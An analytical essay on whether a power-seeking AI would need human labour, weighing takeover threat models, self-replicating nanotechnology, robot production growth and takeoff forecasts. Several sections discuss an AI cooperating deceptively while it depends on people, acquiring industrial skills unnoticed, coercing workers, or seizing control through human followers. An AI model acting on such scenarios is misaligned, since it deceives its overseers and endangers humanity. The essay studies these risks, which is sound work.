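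RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs that need a human body. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count. The commentary's author joined mostly out of curiosity, and others may have done the same, but the number still casts doubt on Lee's hope that people would refuse to take orders from an AI.

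AI agents have placed few such orders so far. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings. According to labels that nobody can verify, humans had posted 676 of them and AI agents 72. Only about half the jobs needed a physical presence. One person earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the client was a human artist. Enough people are willing to do work for AI systems, but few of these systems currently have useful work to offer.

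JURIST points out that no legal system recognises an AI as a person, so no labour law covers an AI as an employer. Andon Labs avoids this problem by employing the staff itself. An AI developer that wanted more data centres could do the same, and most of the builders would not need to know whether a person or an AI had drawn up the schedule.

### Whether an AI could do without its workers

The same dependence matters for safety, because an AI that relies on people has a reason to keep them alive. In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would lose too. The power stations would have no staff, its chips would fail within several years, and nobody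 would be left who knew how to make more.

One of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that a sufficiently clever AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI couldn't be confident of succeeding until it had tried, because having good robot hands doesn't mean knowing how to use them, and that it would be staking its whole future on untested skills.

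The AI might therefore practise making chips and maintaining a power grid first. AI Impacts thinks people would be much more likely to notice this than to notice an AI lying about its goals, because such work is hard to hide. This is probably the strongest reply, but it works only if the practice looks suspicious. If companies already pay AI to run chip factories because it saves money, the AI can get all the practice it needs with people's approval.

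The AI could also persuade or force people with the right skills to keep working until it had learned from them. AI Impacts answers that these people are so numerous and scattered that getting all of them to cooperate would be much harder than winning over a small group. That seems right for open coercion, but in ordinary commerce an electricity company's staff don't have to agree with their customers' aims to keep the power on.

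The last objection is that the AI might not care about surviving. AI Impacts accepts this, but notes that the usual argument for expecting an AI to seize power depends on it having long-term goals, which it has to survive to pursue. Without such goals, it has less reason to attack. AI Impacts still does not treat the danger as zero, because people do sometimes commit murder-suicide.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a power-seeking AI would need a world fit for humans for at least some time, and thought that how long was an interesting question. But he objected that the essay doesn't help answer it, because it never looks at the problem from the AI's perspective. Someone who imagined being the AI and wanting to solve these problems, Byrnes argued, would notice partial solutions to many of them. This criticism is fair, because a list of obstacles is little help in estimating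 how long they would delay a capable planner, as the dispute over salvaged chips and solar panels showed.

A commenter on the essay's forum version, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), replies that the scenario already assumes an AI competent enough to have secured its independence, so it is no objection that today's AI lacks it. The commenter doubts that an AI could get that far within days, but thinks a year or two of unrestricted self-improvement might be enough, especially with human help, in which case the essay rules out only the fastest version of the disaster.

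Another commenter agrees that AI could eventually recreate all human knowledge, but expects the cheapest and quickest path to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. A third worries about an AI that is capable enough to do enormous damage but not to see that it is harming itself, so its dependence on people wouldn't deter it.

### How long cooperation would last

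Some people go further than AI Impacts and argue that a rational AI would cooperate with humans and make itself useful to them, even if it eventually wanted to get rid of them. People are far better than any machine at physical work, and they will do it for money or for a cause. The more useful an AI is to them, the more data centres and power stations they will build for it. Replacing them would take a long time, and other AI systems would appear in the meantime, some of which might defend humans.

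*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that species and groups of humans with conflicting goals have very often settled into arrangements that were not catastrophic for either side, and that there is no reason to expect a different pattern with AGI. But in these arrangements, each side has some power over the other. People have power over AI partly because it needs their work, and the industrial explosion would gradually remove that need.

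The usual reply to the cooperation argument is that it gives an AI a reason to cooperate now but not to keep cooperating. An AI with other plans could accept human help at every step while checking whether it still needed that help. Having several AI systems would help only if some of them cared about people. Proponents sometimes add that an AI that wants to save humanity is as likely as one that wants to destroy it. That might be true of AI systems that valued either outcome for its own sake, but most of the worry is about AI that would remove people because they were in the way of another goal.

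Both sides could be right about different periods. While robots are scarce, an AI that drove people away would give up most of its capacity to grow, but it would lose little once robots cost about a dollar an hour. An AI that cooperated only for its own benefit would therefore have less reason to cooperate as robots got cheaper, even if its goals stayed the same.

### Power without robots

Cooperation with humans also does not guarantee that humans remain in charge. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from a book on existential risk, Ord calls it a "major misconception" that an AI would need robots to take control. Without robots, an AI could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but the most damaging people in history also relied on words to convince millions of others to fight for them. An AI could likewise take control without a body if it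 could get people to act for it.

Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thinks we would be right to worry if a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and that a large population of AI systems without bodies should worry us for the same reason. Using an older forecast of computing costs, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year on the same hardware.

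Neither argument shows that an AI would succeed. Human leaders who won mass support had the advantage of being human, and their followers usually shared some of their aims. But an AI could become dangerous while people still did every repair, so humanity would not necessarily be safe during the years it would take to automate the supply chain.

### Time and warning signs

Dependence on humans does add some delay before the outcome AI Impacts considers, in which AI survives and every human is dead. Even if factories made 10 million humanoid robots a year, replacing 30 million workers would take three years, and the factories would be too large to overlook.

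Companies would build the factories for profit whether or not any AI had plans of its own, so observers could see that AI was becoming less dependent on humans but not why. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an attempted takeover but doubts they would be enough to prevent it. Civil wars and revolutions often have warning signs too, yet people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

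An AI's good behaviour while it depends on people is also poor evidence about its goals. Suppose a new AI is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that a friendly one would cooperate 99% of the time, while a hostile one that still needed human workers would cooperate 95% of the time. After watching it cooperate, we should lower our estimate that it is hostile only from 50% to 49%. Its behaviour would be much better evidence once it no longer needed us, but by then people could not stop it by refusing to work.

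## Technologies that could bypass human industry

An AI would need years to build a robot workforce, but that matters only if it has to build one. Many people who expect a fast takeoff agree that a superintelligence would have to become independent of human workers, but they think it could do so quickly because it wouldn't rebuild today's supply chain. They accept premise 4 of the argument and deny premise 5, that replacing human industry takes a long time.

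The best-known argument that AI could bypass human industry is the second item in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He claims that a mind with enough cognitive power "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He says it needs only a reasonably good channel for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. His usual example is nanotechnology, specifically microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air.

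Yudkowsky offers this example as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might think of something better. A flaw in one design therefore wouldn't refute the claim. But we can't estimate how long it would take to develop designs that nobody has thought of.

AI Impacts objects that an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power and chips. That objection would no longer apply if such machines existed. A few grams of them would also be much easier to overlook than a robot factory.

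### Why copying time matters so much

The replicators in these proposals are small, are made of common elements and copy themselves quickly. Their small size helps with speed because, as Forethought points out, a smaller object has more surface area per gram and so can absorb materials faster. A cube one micrometre across has a million times as much surface area per gram as a cube of the same material one metre across.

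Common elements matter because a replicator needs new materials for every copy. *Grey Goo Is Unlikely* (2023), a post by the blogger bhauth, notes that even iron is often scarce enough to limit the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine that could make all its parts from air, water and sunlight would have complete closure without any mines or factories.

Copying time has the largest effect. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion, which takes thirty years at one doubling a year and thirty days at one a day.

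The size of the first batch matters much less than its doubling time. Suppose a robot industry weighs a million tonnes and doubles every year, while a rival starts with one gram of replicators that double every day. The replicators start a trillion times lighter, but after 40 doublings, or about six weeks, they would outweigh the industry, which would have grown by only 8%.

Some living things copy themselves faster than that. In the table, the figure for bacteria comes from *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), the figure for Wolffia, a rootless floating plant the size of a pinhead, from the Salk Institute (2021), and the figure for rats from Forethought. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives the figures for algae and for the fast-growing solar power system described earlier.

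| | Time to double | Thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 8 minutes | 4 hours |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | about 2 hours | 2.5 days |
| Wolffia | 1 day | 1 month |
| Binder's solar power system | 16 days | 16 months |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 3.5 years |
| Machine-run industry | 1 year | 30 years |

All the organisms in the table grow this fast only in good conditions. Bacteria in extreme environments can take almost 100 million times as long to double as the fastest bacteria, or on the order of a thousand years. How fast a replicator can copy itself therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its design.

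### What living things show

Living cells show that microscopic self-copying machines are possible. A cell builds a copy of itself from simple chemicals, without a supply chain or repair crew, and it follows the plan that von Neumann worked out for self-copying machines.

Forethought expects nanotechnology to be the third stage of the industrial explosion, after AI-directed human labour and robot factories. A cell mostly makes more cells, but Forethought says nanotechnological replicators would have to be able to make the machines that make every other machine in the economy. The replicators might switch automatically from copying themselves to building other things under certain conditions, or they might take instructions from an AI.

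Bacteria may be too simple a comparison, so Forethought also looks at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but flies are weak and not very clever, so Forethought adds rats as a more conservative example. The analogy supports Forethought's estimate that robots could eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, since nobody knows whether they carry over to AI. Rats show that animals with complicated bodies and brains can double in six weeks, but that doesn't establish that anything able to build a power station could double as quickly.

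### Drexler's molecular manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines that could build almost anything by holding molecules and pressing them together at exact positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random until they react. With Drexler's method, a microscopic factory with its own belts, gears and arms could assemble products piece by piece, including other factories.

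The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a nanofactory that might fit on a desk. It would turn simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas into products made of diamond-like material, and it would need electricity and cooling. A single nanofactory would therefore depend on a gas supply and a power grid. Nanofactories would be independent of human industry only if they could also make everything that supplied them.

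Forethought puts nanotechnology last but says AI might develop it before a large robot industry exists. In the debate with Lee, Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI could bypass robots with a more energy-efficient technology inspired by biology. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research. On this route, AI would still need people during the research, though far fewer than it takes to run the supply chain.

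The physical objections to Drexler's designs mostly concern how differently matter behaves at the molecular scale. In *Grey Goo Is Unlikely*, bhauth argues that ordinary heat makes molecular machinery shake violently. A tool that grips and releases single molecules needs flexible parts, as enzymes do, and flexible parts move too much to place anything exactly. Small parts also stick together unless they are in liquid. Building with diamond would require a vacuum inside the machine, and that vacuum would leak whenever materials went in or out. In bhauth's view, a machine that solved these problems would need water, enzymes and most of the other contents of a cell, so any machinery beyond those would add little.

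bhauth's argument is stronger against machines that outperform life than against replicators in general. bhauth defines nanobots as machines whose mechanisms make them superior to all living things, and an AI might not need machines that good. One commenter suggests using cell-like replicators for growth and Drexler's kind of machine only for products valuable enough to justify them, such as computers. Another points out that researchers have simulated tools for placing carbon atoms that look nothing like enzymes. bhauth replies that those tools would work only in a high vacuum.

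According to *"Diamondoid Bacteria" Nanobots* (titotal, 2023), the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to be assembling complex structures in large quantities by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030, but the roughly one dozen papers its researchers published were all theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. With the better of two tip materials, the atoms failed to stay on the surface in four out of five attempts. In a later simulation by the project, the tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

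Only one laboratory tried the experiments. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images, because the surface and the microscope tip were so hard to prepare. Without better images, the team could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. They then moved to silicon, where they operated a tiny mechanical switch.

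A single underfunded project is weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence with many laboratories would progress, but stronger evidence that calculation can't replace experiments. The computational physicist titotal thinks that theorists could easily miss a problem like this one and that people outside the field could hardly have predicted it.

### Falling back on larger machines

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post whose author admits to knowing little physics, argues that the failure of Drexler's designs would hardly matter, because there are so many possible designs that an objection to one rarely rules out the others. People are biological machines that build power stations, so an AI might create organisms that do the same. DNA can store about 215 petabytes per gram, which is plenty for the plans. If that didn't work either, AI could use robot factories that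 copy themselves. The post cites an estimate that these could double every five weeks, in which case thirty doublings would take about three years.

A commenter doubts that such a factory could copy itself so quickly. A good machine shop can make most of the parts of another machine shop, but the commenter guesses that making all those parts would take about five years. That is 50 times as long as the post's estimate, and it leaves out electronics and other parts that the shop can't make. The commenter also asks why we should expect to go straight from no artificial replicators to ones that outgrow human industry. There would probably be a stage in between, when the machines could copy most of themselves but still needed to import some processed materials, which would limit their growth.

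### Limits on replication speed

Physics does not seem to set a universal minimum for copying time. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a lower bound on the free energy, or energy available to do work, that a self-copying system must dissipate. According to MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow?*, it is an open question how close living cells come to the theoretical minimum of heat. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues from basic thermodynamics that there can be no universal link between the energy a replicator dissipates and how fast it can grow, although many people read England's bound as such a link.

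Particular replicators are still limited by the energy needed to make materials. According to Binder, the theoretical minimum for most materials is a few to a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. Even a superintelligence could therefore save little energy on these metals, except by using less of them.

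Growing living matter doesn't take much less energy than making steel. The growth yield given in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* implies that bacteria use about 10 megajoules for each kilogram they grow, not counting what they lose in getting usable energy from their food. Binder's figure for steel is 13 megajoules per kilogram. Cells can copy themselves so quickly because each one needs very little material and can start work almost at once.

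For a replicator that lives on sunlight, the material it needs per square metre limits its speed. If each square metre of replicators weighs *m* kilograms, each kilogram takes *e* joules to make, and each square metre collects *P* watts of usable power, the shortest possible doubling time in seconds is

0.69 × *m* × *e* ÷ *P*

At a sunny site, Binder's thin solar panel would average about 40 watts per square metre over day and night. If replicators took as much energy per kilogram to build as bacteria, a layer weighing 100 grams per square metre, about the same as the panel, could double in five hours. A layer weighing 10 kilograms per square metre would need at least 20 days. Solar energy would therefore allow one doubling a day, but only for a very thin layer.

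The growth would also have to stop. After about 45 doublings from one gram, this thin layer would collect as much power as humanity now uses, and after eight or nine more it would cover all the Earth's land. Growth would probably slow well before that, because replicators in the middle of a patch would have no free ground beside them. Rare ingredients could also run out. Binder's panel contains iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would last only two or three doublings of the world's power supply, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

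The fastest algae avoid some of these limits because they do less than an economy would need. Binder notes that they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or send energy over long distances. Nanotechnology that did these things would need batteries and power lines, which have their own physical limits, and would still take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days if the nanotechnology could do all its work where it collected the energy. This estimate covers only energy, and Binder's main calculations leave out atom-by-atom manufacturing as too speculative.

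### From replicators to computers

To be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, AIs have to make more copies of themselves, so they need computing as well as energy. Starting from one gram, the thin layer would collect enough power for the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene after 32 doublings, but it wouldn't produce any chips.

A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* thinks that engineered biology is more promising than Drexler's machines but sees no obvious way for it to make the chips that AI runs on. Living tissue can compute, as brains do, and bhauth notes that brains use less energy than chips for many tasks. But an AI designed for chips would have to find a way to run on entirely different hardware. Otherwise, the replicators would have to build chip factories, which would again require pure silicon and precise lithography.

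Even if replicators supplied only electricity and simple parts, an AI could use them to keep existing data centres running for years without people, which might be long enough for it to solve the remaining problems.

### How long the research would take

If replicators copied themselves once a day, almost all the delay would come from inventing them. If the research took five years and the replicators then needed 40 doublings, copying would take 40 days, or about 2% of the total time. Doubling the copying speed would save 20 days, while halving the research time would save two and a half years.

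*AGI Ruin* argues that a mind much smarter than ours could learn more from the same evidence, which is a reason to expect the research to be short. In theory, each bit of information can rule out at most half the remaining possibilities, so an ideal researcher could find the right design among a million equally likely ones with only 20 yes-or-no experiments (2^20 is about a million). If each experiment depended on the one before, all 20 would take 20 days at a day each, or 20 months at a month each.

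Real experiments could do better or worse. One detailed measurement can provide far more than one bit, but the Nottingham team learned little from its ten months of work on diamond beyond how hard diamond is to work with. The right design also might not be among the researcher's initial million. Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI to learn nanotechnology from a million failed attempts, because they would be too expensive. It would have to apply what it learned in training to a very different problem.

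Correct calculations have sometimes come decades before working machines. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they could work as he envisioned. Epoch AI chose these cases to show that people can predict technologies from physics, and admits that it picked successes. If AI made all the intervening work ten times as fast, the waits would shrink to about four years and two years. But much of that work was building and testing, which more intelligence speeds up least.

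Epoch AI finds that almost nobody has estimated how hard such technologies would be for AI to develop, and the only public example it could think of is Binder's work on energy. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology and estimating how long it would take a specified number of AI workers with specified abilities, speed and equipment to develop it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, we would at least know which further abilities the forecast depends on.

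Without such estimates, the forecasts differ widely. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, Cotra expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. In the debate with Cotra, Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find some way to do without people, but thinks it might take a new paradigm and decades of development. Both forecasts are compatible with Binder's claims about energy and bhauth's about diamond.

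The research might also need more computing power than exists when it starts. Another commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* suggests that the best AI the available chips can run may not be clever enough to design replicators. Software improvements might not make up the difference. The AI would then have to wait, possibly for many years, while people or robots built more chip factories.

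## How the requirement changes forecasts of takeoff

A wait for robots or chip factories lengthens takeoff only if it comes before the event that ends takeoff. To see which forecasts it affects, we can divide takeoff into three intervals:

- **Cognitive:** from automated AI research to superhuman cognition.
- **Replacement:** from superhuman cognition to the first industry that can run without people.
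- **Expansion:** from that industry to a machine-run one larger than all of today's industry.

The independence argument mainly lengthens forecasts of the replacement interval, because most of the work in that interval is physical. Factories have to make the robots, the robots have to get to the mines and power stations, and people have to repair the robots until they can repair each other.

The cognitive interval gets longer only if AI runs short of chips before it becomes superhuman. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, using the same chips. If AI did need more chips, human workers could keep supplying them.

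How long expansion takes depends on the size of the first independent industry. If it produces 1% of today's industrial output, it needs 6.6 doublings to catch up, which would take five to eight years at Binder's calculated rate of 9 to 14 months per doubling. But an AI pursuing growth has good reason to keep its human workers while they are still useful, so industry might already be larger than today's when it can first run without people. The expansion interval would then be zero, and most of the growth would have happened while people were still working.

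### An example with robots

In the debate with Lee, Cotra points out that if AI could control existing robot bodies well enough, the remaining question would be how many it needs. Suppose independence takes 100 million robots, and factories make 10 million in the first year. A total of 100 million is about three robots for each of 30 million workers in the AI supply chain, and 10 million a year is at the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030.

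If output doubles every year, factories make 10 million robots, then 20 million, then 40 million, for a total of 70 million after three years. Another 80 million in the fourth year bring the total to 150 million. The table gives total production in millions for this and other growth rates.

| Annual output | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
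| Stays the same | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 years |
| Doubles every three years | 10 | 23 | 38 | 58 | 84 | 115 | 5.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 | 310 | 630 | 3.4 years |
| Doubles every six months | 10 | 50 | 210 | 850 | 3,410 | 13,650 | 2.3 years |

Doubling six times as fast shortens the wait by only a little over half, from 5.5 years to 2.3, because 10 million a year is already a high rate. The time needed to reach that rate varies much more. The world made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so reaching 10 million a year takes 9.3 doublings. Counting those years, the hundred-millionth robot arrives in about 2032 if output doubles every six months, 2038 if it doubles every year, and 2058 if it doubles every three years.

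Forecasters who disagree by decades might therefore disagree mainly about one growth rate. Cotra asked Lee whether we should extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee replied that production and cost are very predictable once scaling has started, but that repairs are a separate problem. Humanoids that can't yet do the work also aren't evidence that the relevant trend has begun.

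If robot production grows slowly, wear would add to the delay. If each robot lasts five years and output stays at 10 million a year, there will never be more than 50 million in use, fewer than the target requires. If output doubles every year, factories reach the target before the first robots wear out.

Robots made before superhuman cognition arrives also count towards the total. If 70 million already exist by then and factories are making 80 million a year, the replacement interval lasts less than five months. If none exist, it takes the full 3.4 years from the first 10 million, plus however long it takes to build those factories. The length of the interval therefore depends on when superhuman cognition arrives as well as on how fast the number of robots grows. Suppose there will be enough robots in 2038 whatever happens in software. The interval would then last ten years if superhuman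 AI arrived in 2028, but only three if it arrived in 2035. Faster progress in software can therefore bring superintelligence sooner without bringing independence sooner, unless the superintelligence helps the factories grow faster.

### Which milestone each forecast dates

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect it within a few years. Much of the apparent disagreement about takeoff comes from comparing dates for different events.

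The most recent forecasts of automated AI research are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. At that point, roughly, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. This is similar to Cotra's definition of parity in AI research, which also compares losing the people with losing the machines.

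Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They interpret this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Simple extrapolations of several trends now put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

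METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, so the estimate is a weak basis for a precise date. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the easier milestone of automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the latest change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

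Cotra's dates for AI research, which she gave earlier in 2026, are a few years later. She thinks AI would get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks if it had to do the research alone. But she expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. If those intervals hold, people will be hindering AI research by about 2031.

Superhuman cognition is a later milestone. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from late November, compares the views of Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. They differ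 mainly over software-only growth. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that better AI could make ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed stock of chips and data more efficiently. The podcast's host expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

The dates for self-sufficient AI are much further apart. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that it might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee's median is 50 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the AI in *AI 2027* could move against humans as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them. That date assumes everything happens quickly and is not anyone's median. The table lists the forecasts by milestone, counting Cotra's and Lee's years from 2026.

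| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 |
| | Zvi | Under 50% in 2027 |
| | Cotra | Parity about 2030, supremacy about 2031 |
| Superhuman cognition | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| | Kokotajlo | Over 50% before 2029 |
| | Erdil | About 20% before 2029 |
| | Patel | By 2030 |
| Full automation | Erdil | Median 2040 |
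| Self-sufficient AI | *AI 2027* scenario | As early as 2030 |
| | Cotra | Possible by 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |
| | Lee | Under 10% by 2046, median 2076, 10–20% never |

The earliest and latest dates in the table are 49 years apart, but they are for different milestones. The forecasters differ by only a few years on automated research. The probabilities of superhuman cognition before 2029 range from about 20% to over 50%, which Kokotajlo and Erdil don't consider a huge gap. Cotra's date and Lee's median for self-sufficient AI are about 40 years apart. If full automation includes physical work, Erdil's date for it is only four years after Cotra's date for self-sufficient AI.

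Most of the remaining disagreement is about the replacement interval. According to Cotra, Lee wrote that it wouldn't be surprising if, within ten years, AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency but not enough bodies. On that view, AI could reach superhuman cognition in the 2030s but not become independent until decades later. Cotra's forecast is inconsistent with a delay that long.

Cotra's forecast also includes two routes to AI self-sufficiency: humanoid robots, or a superintelligence inventing something like nanotechnology. She thinks it is hard to justify a very low probability for the second. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that robots have a 40% chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years, and that a technology that bypasses them has an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%, so self-sufficiency can be more likely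 than not even if robots alone probably won't achieve it. Lee estimates a chance of less than 10% within 20 years, which can be right only if both routes are very unlikely to succeed even in twice the time.

The independence argument is no reason to postpone some of the most alarming forecasts. In a comment Zvi quotes, Lifland is very worried that "humanity might no longer be in control of our future" within 3 to 12 months. AI could take control through human followers long before robots could replace them. Zvi separates the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome from the time until everyone is dead. If AI wants to survive and needs people to keep its power on, it has a reason to delay killing everyone, but not to delay taking control.

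### When industry makes takeoff faster

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project predict a faster takeoff when they account for physical industry, whereas the independence argument implies a slower one. Their model covers AI progress from automated coding to AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but it leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design and production. In August 2026 Halstead judged that including this would make that period quite unlikely to last five years or more, and therefore capped three quarters of the model's runs at ten, five or two years. Lifland also adjusted toward a faster takeoff to account for automated hardware research, hardware production and the rest of the economy.

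Halstead made a smaller correction for delays by requiring takeoff to last at least six months in a quarter of the runs, because real research may include sequential steps that the model leaves out.

The independence argument and Halstead's adjustment start from different baselines. If software alone would produce superhuman AI within a year, a later milestone that requires new factories can only add time. But if software progress would otherwise stall for ten years, an industry that supplied a thousand times as many chips would end the stall sooner. Takeoff as a whole is less likely to be very short because it requires physical growth, and less likely to be very long because such growth is possible.

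In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model how better technology in one industry can make research more productive in others. In their model, a richer economy can also pay for more research. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, which happens if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

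Two connected sectors can sustain an explosion together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips leads to 0.7% in chips and 0.4% in software. If only software can improve, the gains shrink from 1% to 0.7% to 0.49%, and eventually add up to about 3.3%. If both improve by 1%, the next gain is 1.1% in each, then 1.21%, and the gains keep growing.

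In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This counts against premise 4 of the independence argument, because people would still do nearly all the work outside software. Apparently, an economy can accelerate a long way before its machines can operate without people. However, the simulation doesn't estimate when machines would become independent. Like any result with a singularity, it also can't be literally true if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

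The model also depends on how much extra researchers help. As Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. That is true only if researchers can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. If a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence, extra researchers can make it at most ten times as fast. Epoch AI still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion.

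Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether it will.

### A slow start and a fast finish

The economists Trammell and Korinek review what would happen if AI could do essentially all work. They conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. This is compatible with the model of connected sectors, which Korinek also helped develop, because the explosion in that model includes some automation outside software research.

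If Trammell and Korinek are right, superhuman AI might have a modest effect on the size of the economy for some years. Machines would have automated research, but people would still do most physical production. Growth would rise sharply once machines could make more machines.

Economic growth can seem slow even after machines can copy themselves. Suppose these machines produce 1% of total output and double their production every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Total output grows by 4% in the first year, a rate many countries have reached without such machines. After three years the growth rate is almost 10%, and after seven it is 53%. It rises because the machines' share of output has grown from 1% to about half, even though each part of the economy is still growing at its original rate. Someone who watched total output for only the first two years could easily conclude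 that automation was having little effect.

If physical growth starts later, it could be steeper, because better AI would direct it from the beginning. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects the AI produced by automated research to learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Those skills would include robot control, mining and chipmaking. She thinks automating AI production would then mainly require making enough machines and putting AI to work in enough places.

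The robot example shows how an industry that starts later can reach a billion robots sooner. Suppose one industry begins now, making 10 million robots a year, and its output doubles every year. Another begins two years later at the same rate, but superhuman AI runs it and its output doubles every six months. The early industry makes its hundred-millionth robot 3.4 years from now, and the late one 4.3 years from now. But the late industry makes its billionth robot first, after 6.1 years rather than 6.6. The two-year delay therefore postpones independence by less than a year and brings the billionth robot forward by about six months.

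In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the possibility that the number of robots eventually doubles every week. Thirty such doublings would take about seven months, so the years before this growth began would make up almost all of takeoff. If that wait lasted ten years, takeoff would be slow by its total length, but people would have very little time to respond to the growth itself.

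A late start could instead be less steep, because manufacturers learn by making things, and an industry that starts late has had less practice and has fewer robot factories to begin with. The late start would be steeper only if better designs and control made up for the lost experience. If robot companies are already expanding before superhuman AI arrives, the AI could speed up an experienced industry, which would then grow faster than either industry in the example.

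### Signs to watch

In their debate, Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their forecasts. Other forecasters have made predictions that we can check sooner.

- **Robot hands:** Cotra wants a graph of how fast they are improving. She also asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost.
- **Control of robots:** Cotra would expect self-sufficient AI later if robots stopped getting better at coping with small changes around them. Erdil expects AI by the end of 2027 that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.
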